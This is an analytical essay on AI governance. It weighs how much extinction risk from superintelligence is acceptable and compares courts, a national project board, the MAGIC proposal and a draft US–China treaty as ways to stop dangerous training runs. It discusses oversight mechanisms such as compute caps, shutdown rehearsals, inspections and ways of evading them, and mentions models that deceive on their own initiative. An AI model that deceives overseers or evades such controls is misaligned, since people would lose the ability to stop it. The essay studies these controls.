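The biggest omission is people not yet born. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and acknowledges that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future people count. If humanity could otherwise last for a billion years, postponing a benefit by one year loses about a billionth of it. By the waiting formula, that year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in a billion. The case for waiting is weaker if something else might destroy humanity first. If superintelligence would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of extinction from other causes, each year of waiting has to reduce the danger from AI by about that much to be worthwhile.

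Jones found that giving later years more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether the AI improves health. With infinite wealth, no gain in health and $\gamma$ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, mainly because all later generations would live longer too. In that version the population also grows faster forever, but Jones shows that the effect doesn't depend on this. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, adding up everyone's years still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

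Kent's limit of $10^{-22}$ and Jones's 91% both come from concern for the future. Kent leaves out the benefits of the AI, while Jones compares taking the gamble with never having the AI. If future generations could have the same medicine after another century of safety research, they would lose very little by the delay and avoid much of the danger. Concern for them is therefore mostly a reason to wait, though the people who would die during that century have a strong reason not to.

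### Unequal gains and missing consent

People alive today would not all choose the same risk. Suppose a successful superintelligence produced a treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life. An 80-year-old who expects to live another 8 years would gain life expectancy at any risk below 71%, while a 20-year-old who expects another 60 should refuse any risk above 25%. Someone who will never receive the treatment has no reason to accept any risk, but an average over the whole population hides this group.

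Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from building superintelligence sooner, so he argues that a policy that prioritises the worst-off should move faster. Someone who thinks that 70 years is a full life and that further years add little would give more weight to the young and wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people dislike extreme old age mainly for its illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

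Wealth has a similar effect in Jones's model. With $\gamma$ at 2, an average American should not accept a 2% yearly risk in exchange for 10% growth, because a year of life is worth six times their annual consumption. For someone who consumes half as much, the multiple is 2.5, so the same gamble looks attractive. But the model assumes that poor people would share in the growth, which no developer can promise.

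The people who decide may gain more than anyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish decision-makers who care about their own survival would accept a higher risk. It adds that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, since a safer system may tempt such people to launch when they otherwise would not.

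Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who chooses the operation for himself, whoever launches a superintelligence takes a risk on everyone's behalf. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also objects that the calculations ignore most of what people want. He suspects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth accepting for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1%. That is a guess, and someone with a terminal illness might answer differently. But a count of life-years does leave out the loss to people who want their grandchildren to inherit a world much like this one.

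Consent doesn't fit into the break-even formula, because it concerns who may accept a risk and not how large the risk is.

### What experts can calculate, and what they need to be told

Experts can do much of this work, but their calculations need answers to questions that are not about AI or economics.

| What experts can estimate | What someone else has to decide |
|---|---|
| The chance of extinction now and after a delay | Whether extinction is worse than the same number of expected deaths |
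| How much richer people would be and how much longer they would live | How much more wealth and life are worth to people who already have plenty |
| How many people would die during a delay | How much future generations count |
| Who would receive the benefits | Whether gains for some people can justify risks to others, and whose consent is necessary |

The division isn't exact. Economists can estimate $\gamma$ and the value people place on a year of life from the choices people make between pay and safety. But those choices involve small risks to one person, and using them to weigh the risk of human extinction is itself a value judgement.

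Experts who don't get these answers will supply their own, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a panel agrees that a system would raise growth to 10% a year, have no effect on health, and carry a 2% chance of extinction. In Jones's second model, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9% if $\gamma$ is 2 and 1.9% if $\gamma$ is 3, so the panel should approve the system in the first case and refuse it in the second. An economist who chose between these values without saying so would be doing what Kent complained of at Brookhaven.

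A legislature could avoid this by giving reviewers a range of values and asking whether their verdict changes across that range. Marlin fails on the universities' estimate whether or not future generations count. On the company's estimate of 1 in 100,000, Marlin passes if only the living count, but fails if Kent's $10^{17}$ future lives count as well, because the expected loss is then a trillion lives, compared with a million saved.

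## Who would have the power to stop a system from being built

Suppose a review panel accepts the universities' figure of 1 in 1,000 and refuses to approve Marlin, the hypothetical drug-discovery model. For the refusal to matter, the panel must know about the training run before it begins and have the legal authority to block it. It needs access to the training plans, the code and the test results of Marlin's predecessor, along with staff who can tell whether the company has described them honestly. The refusal must also bind the company's rivals. Otherwise, one of them can train a similar model a few months later and create much the same danger.

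Bodies with some of these powers are easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute had the staff and access to test GPT-6 Astra, but could not delay its release. An American judge can order a company to stop, but has no staff who understand AI and learns of a danger only if somebody sues.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Opponents of CERN's collider went to court in Switzerland, Germany, Strasbourg and Hawaii, and Johnson followed the cases until late 2009. The Swiss suit failed because CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from legal process. The treaties also require CERN to offer some way of settling disputes, such as arbitration, but CERN controls the form. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked for such a process.

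In Germany, the plaintiff wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. The Federal Constitutional Court turned the complaint down in 2010, holding that the size of an alleged disaster doesn't excuse a plaintiff from explaining how the experiment could cause it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

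Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the strangelet scare, brought the Hawaii case with Luis Sancho. They sued the US government, which had helped to pay for the collider, under a law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor took them seriously and wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". But she dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small for the law to apply, and suggested that they take a policy disagreement to politicians. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm gave Wagner no standing to sue. Even a victory would only have paused American participation while officials wrote an impact statement.

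None of these courts decided whether the collider was dangerous. Johnson thinks a better-designed American case might have reached that question. CERN has no immunity in the United States, and he thinks an Illinois court would have had jurisdiction because CERN relies on Fermilab, in Illinois, for part of its computing. The plaintiffs would then have needed a judge willing to forbid something merely because it was too risky, which American judges rarely do.

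His best precedent is a 1946 case from Kentucky. A railway asked a court to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up the slope above the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing. The appeal court reversed the decision and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", although that principle, taken literally, would have closed the railway too.

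### Johnson's case for judges

CERN is an international body, but the RHIC collider belongs to the US government. Johnson argues in his later article that American law leaves such projects almost unchecked. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. A 1946 law allows claims for compensation, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. It doesn't let a judge order an agency to stop, and it excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, such as how much risk to accept. A second law from the same year lets courts review agencies' regulations and rulings, but barely covers experiments that agencies run themselves. Johnson thinks Congress left this gap by accident, because agencies did not yet do much large-scale science.

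The Department of Energy could decide for itself to upgrade RHIC and extend its programme without a new safety assessment, and NASA could decide for itself whether to launch spacecraft powered by plutonium. Critics say such a spacecraft might cause millions of cancers if it burned up in the atmosphere. Johnson would let people challenge these decisions in court, before judges who did not defer to the agency.

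The most serious objection comes from Johnson's own earlier article, where he explains that a judge may have to rule on a temporary ban as little as ten days after the defendant learns of the case. Under one common test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that a ban would do far less harm than its absence. The end of the world outweighs any delay, so the plaintiff wins if the questions are serious, but the judge has no good way to tell whether they are. Johnson spent much longer on the physics than a judge could, and still did not feel able to say which side was right. A temporary ban might also last for years, until the end of the trial. Judges would stop a great deal of harmless research if they took every well-described catastrophe seriously, but their review would add nothing if they simply trusted the defendant's experts.

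American judges can appoint their own experts, which would help. But the quality of the ruling would then depend mostly on those experts, so courts would still need the kind of review the proposed rule describes.

Some of the obstacles would disappear in a suit against a private AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no immunity, and both are headquartered in California. Johnson gives two main reasons why American courts rarely forbid negligence in advance. The first is that the injury has not happened and may never happen, which would also be true of Marlin. The second is that such suits seldom arise, because people rarely know beforehand who will injure them and safety regulations usually deal with the danger first. Suits over frontier AI could easily arise, because there are only a few, well-known developers and no American law requires them to get permission to train a model.

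Anyone suing would also have to find out about Marlin before training began, and then show more than the speculative fear that failed in Wagner's appeal. An order would bind only the company that lost, so its competitors could carry on until someone sued them too. Courts look more useful as a backup, enforcing a duty to hold a review or overturning a verdict from reviewers who had broken their own rules. Judges routinely do this kind of work without having to decide who is right about the science.

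### The board of a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over AGI development and puts it into a single project, but takes no position on whether the government should do so. An act of Congress would give the project's board the power to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power, and the use of a finished model for certain kinds of research. The president would appoint the board's members and the Senate would confirm them, much as with the two federal bodies that oversee nuclear safety.

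The technical staff would have to present a safety case before training began, after the first long stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model, and each time it gained access to new systems or data. The board would need a supermajority to let the work continue, so a minority of worried members could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

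A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and forecast the risk several steps ahead, but would have no say in whether to proceed. The idea draws on a 1983 report from the US National Research Council, which warned that estimates become distorted when people mix them up with decisions about what to do. The Council did not recommend separate staff, because it feared the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify the separation, and proposes weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch.

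The board, however, would decide both how much risk was acceptable and whether the model met that standard. Congress would therefore be delegating value judgements as well as technical ones, unless it wrote some of the value judgements into the act.

The proposal also has a sensible plan for emergencies. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Keeping it halted would need approval from more and more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. That system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

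But the government would own the project, choose the board and worry about losing to China, which is close to the arrangement Johnson criticised. If the project went ahead despite outsiders' objections, the government's immunity would also make it harder to sue than a private company. The two nuclear bodies that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as models are not very reassuring either. One oversees the Department of Energy's weapons facilities, and the department has to answer its recommendations but may reject them. The other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes binding decisions, though mostly about power stations that the government doesn't own.

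In the United States, the board's refusal might apply to every developer. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to control so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute this. The board would have no authority over foreign developers.

### MAGIC and the compute cap

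*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes dealing with foreign developers by giving the most dangerous research to one international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). The proposal, written for Britain's 2023 AI summit, relies on a cap on the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

Only MAGIC could train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti also wants a lower "danger threshold", for which he gives no figure. A company that wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator approved by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. It might have to show, for instance, that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Companies could train models below the danger threshold without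 restriction.

This puts the burden of proof on the builder, as the proposed rule does. Miotti admits that AI experts don't know how to provide the evidence he asks for, so at first the regulator would probably have to refuse most applications. The effect of these refusals would depend on where MAGIC set the danger threshold.

MAGIC could also order companies to stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use. It would rehearse these orders regularly, perhaps by having OpenAI switch off ChatGPT for a few minutes. Each rehearsal would cause little disruption and would show whether the order reached the right people.

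The weak point is MAGIC's own research. Its scientists and the world's leaders would decide together when it was safe to build something more powerful, and nobody else would have to agree. Those scientists would have joined an institution that exists to work on such systems. The consortium would remove commercial pressure, but the scientists at Los Alamos had strong reasons to want the bomb to work even without that pressure.

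Miotti hoped that most of the leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. They did not.

### The draft US–China agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has published a more detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Any country could join, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto a decision.

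The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave those below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. For runs between these limits, a government would have to report each one before it began, hand over the code and data for inspection, and estimate the computing involved. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then visit the site, and training could not start until both had approved it in writing. A technical body under a director-general would keep a list of permitted training methods and could pause a run that started to show worrying abilities.

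These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly 4 and 5 times the maximum training compute. The plan is therefore mostly a ban, and its reviewers would mainly look at models smaller than those already in use. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Marlin's developer might ask for one, but a model that could design pathogens would be an unlikely candidate.

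To stop people from evading the limits, the treaty would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running flat out would need about two years to reach the ban:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

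However, they would pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week, so small groups could quite easily train models that should have been inspected.

Better training methods are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would originally have needed about 240 times as much computing. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They don't like this, but think the cap would fail without it. This is the hardest part of the plan to accept, because a government could misuse the power to watch researchers, and it is hard to distinguish improving an ordinary program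 from advancing towards superintelligence.

They acknowledge that the United States would also give up its lead, some secrets would probably leak, and people would miss any benefits of the models that weren't built. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it soon. Someone who believed the sceptics' figure of 0.12% by 2100 could reasonably prefer a much lighter treaty.

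### Whether states already have a duty to act

All these institutions need new laws or treaties, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The argument starts from the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. The principle appears in treaties on climate change, biodiversity and dangerous chemicals, and the article argues that it has become a general principle of law.

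The article combines this with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. The UN's Human Rights Committee has applied the right to rising seas that might endanger people in 10 to 15 years. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes. States must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. If AI belongs in that category, a government that lets a company train Marlin without a licence is breaking the law even if nothing goes wrong.

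The argument is ingenious, but much of it is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The duty falls on states, not directly on companies, and each state may choose how to fulfil it, so a weak audit law might be enough. China has never ratified the treaty that the Human Rights Committee interprets, and the European court rejected the collider request without giving a reason. The argument could help people who want a parliament to create a binding review, but it would not give anyone the power to refuse Marlin in the meantime.

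### Panels that can only report

Governments have so far agreed much more easily on panels that have no power to stop a system from being built. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appoints its 40 experts, who summarise research without telling governments what to do. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and several others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, modelled on the UN's climate panel. It would also assess the evidence and leave decisions to governments.

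| Design | Who appoints the experts | What triggers a review | Who decides | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American court | Each side hires its own; the judge may add others | Somebody sues | A judge | The defendant must stop, at least until the trial |
| National project board | The president, with the Senate's approval | A new level of computing power or a new research use | The board | The project stays at that checkpoint |
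| MAGIC | MAGIC hires researchers from member countries | Training above the danger threshold | An approved regulator, or MAGIC for its own models | The developer may not train the model |
| Draft US–China agreement | The two governments | Training above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors from both countries | Training may not begin |
| Existing legal duty | Each state | Each state's own law | Each state's regulator | Whatever national law provides |
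| UN panel and proposed safety panel | Governments | A schedule of reports | Nobody | They cannot refuse |

An advisory panel could settle some factual disputes in advance, so that a reviewer with 30 days to judge a training run would not have to start from nothing. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is also advisory, has published assessments since 1990, and global emissions have risen for most of that time.

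### Rivalry between states

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Knowing this, a national board would be under pressure to approve a model it thought too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she concedes that fear of falling behind could still influence its members.

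The inspectors in the draft agreement would have the opposite bias, because a Chinese inspector has a reason to refuse any American model, even a safe one. This is a little like the two opposed teams that Calogero favoured, since each side would look hard for faults in the other's work, but nobody neutral would choose between them. Each country could retaliate by refusing the other's models, which might discourage unfair refusals or might lead both countries to refuse every model.

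In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These are roughly the kind of small, trust-building steps that Scher and colleagues propose to take before their treaty, though they fall far short of letting Chinese officials into an American data centre.

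The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for coordination between companies and between countries, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The companies can slow down without his support, but they cannot give a reviewer power over all their competitors.

### Secrecy and speed

Under the draft agreement, developers would have to show their code and data to officials from a rival country. Inspectors would work on site and could not take away any storage devices, but they could still remember what they saw. The greater danger is a project that nobody reports. Governments could look for one by tracing chip sales, watching for unusual electricity use and protecting whistleblowers. These methods should work better for finding a huge data centre than for finding chips hidden before the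 treaty began, and there are more of those chips to find each year.

Treaties also take a long time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, while AI developers release new models every few months. The draft agreement at least allows for quick changes once it is in force. The director-general could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

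A court can impose a temporary ban within weeks, but a full trial might outlast the model's commercial life, so the temporary ruling would in effect be final. The national board would probably be the fastest, because its members could see the project's records at any time and would not have to negotiate with anyone.

### Danger that appears after training

A model can pass a review and become dangerous later. Its owner may train it further, connect it to other software or give it more time to work on each problem, and users may discover abilities that the testers missed. The national board handles this best, because it would review the model again whenever the model got new permissions. The draft agreement limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but a better way of prompting a model doesn't count as training and would need no approval. Scher and colleagues admit that once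 a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more intrusive than controlling training alone, and they use this as an argument for stopping early.

Miotti's emergency order would work only for models that run on a company's own computers. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, or a thief has copied it, an order to the company would not shut down the copies other people hold. Before training began, reviewers would therefore have to ask whether the developer intended to publish the model for download and how well it could protect the files from theft.

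### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence that reviewers can stop a system from being built would be a case in which they refused to approve a training run that a developer badly wanted, the developer obeyed, and its rivals did not train the same thing. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't qualify, since the company made that decision on its own.

Governments could test reviewers before relying on them to stop a system from being built. The test's organisers could give reviewers files on 20 planned models, hide serious flaws in some of the plans, and allow 30 days to rule on each, the same time the FDA has before a drug trial. The results would show how many of the dangerous plans the reviewers refused and how many of the safe ones they approved. Both numbers matter because a reviewer who gave every plan the same ruling would provide no information about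 which ones were dangerous.

The United States and China could also test whether inspectors would detect cheating. Each would start several harmless training runs of an agreed size at secret sites, and the other would try to find them before they finished. If the inspectors found nearly all of them, a government that stopped its own developers could be fairly confident that the other had stopped its developers too. If they missed half, neither government would have much reason to accept the reviewers' refusal to approve a system.
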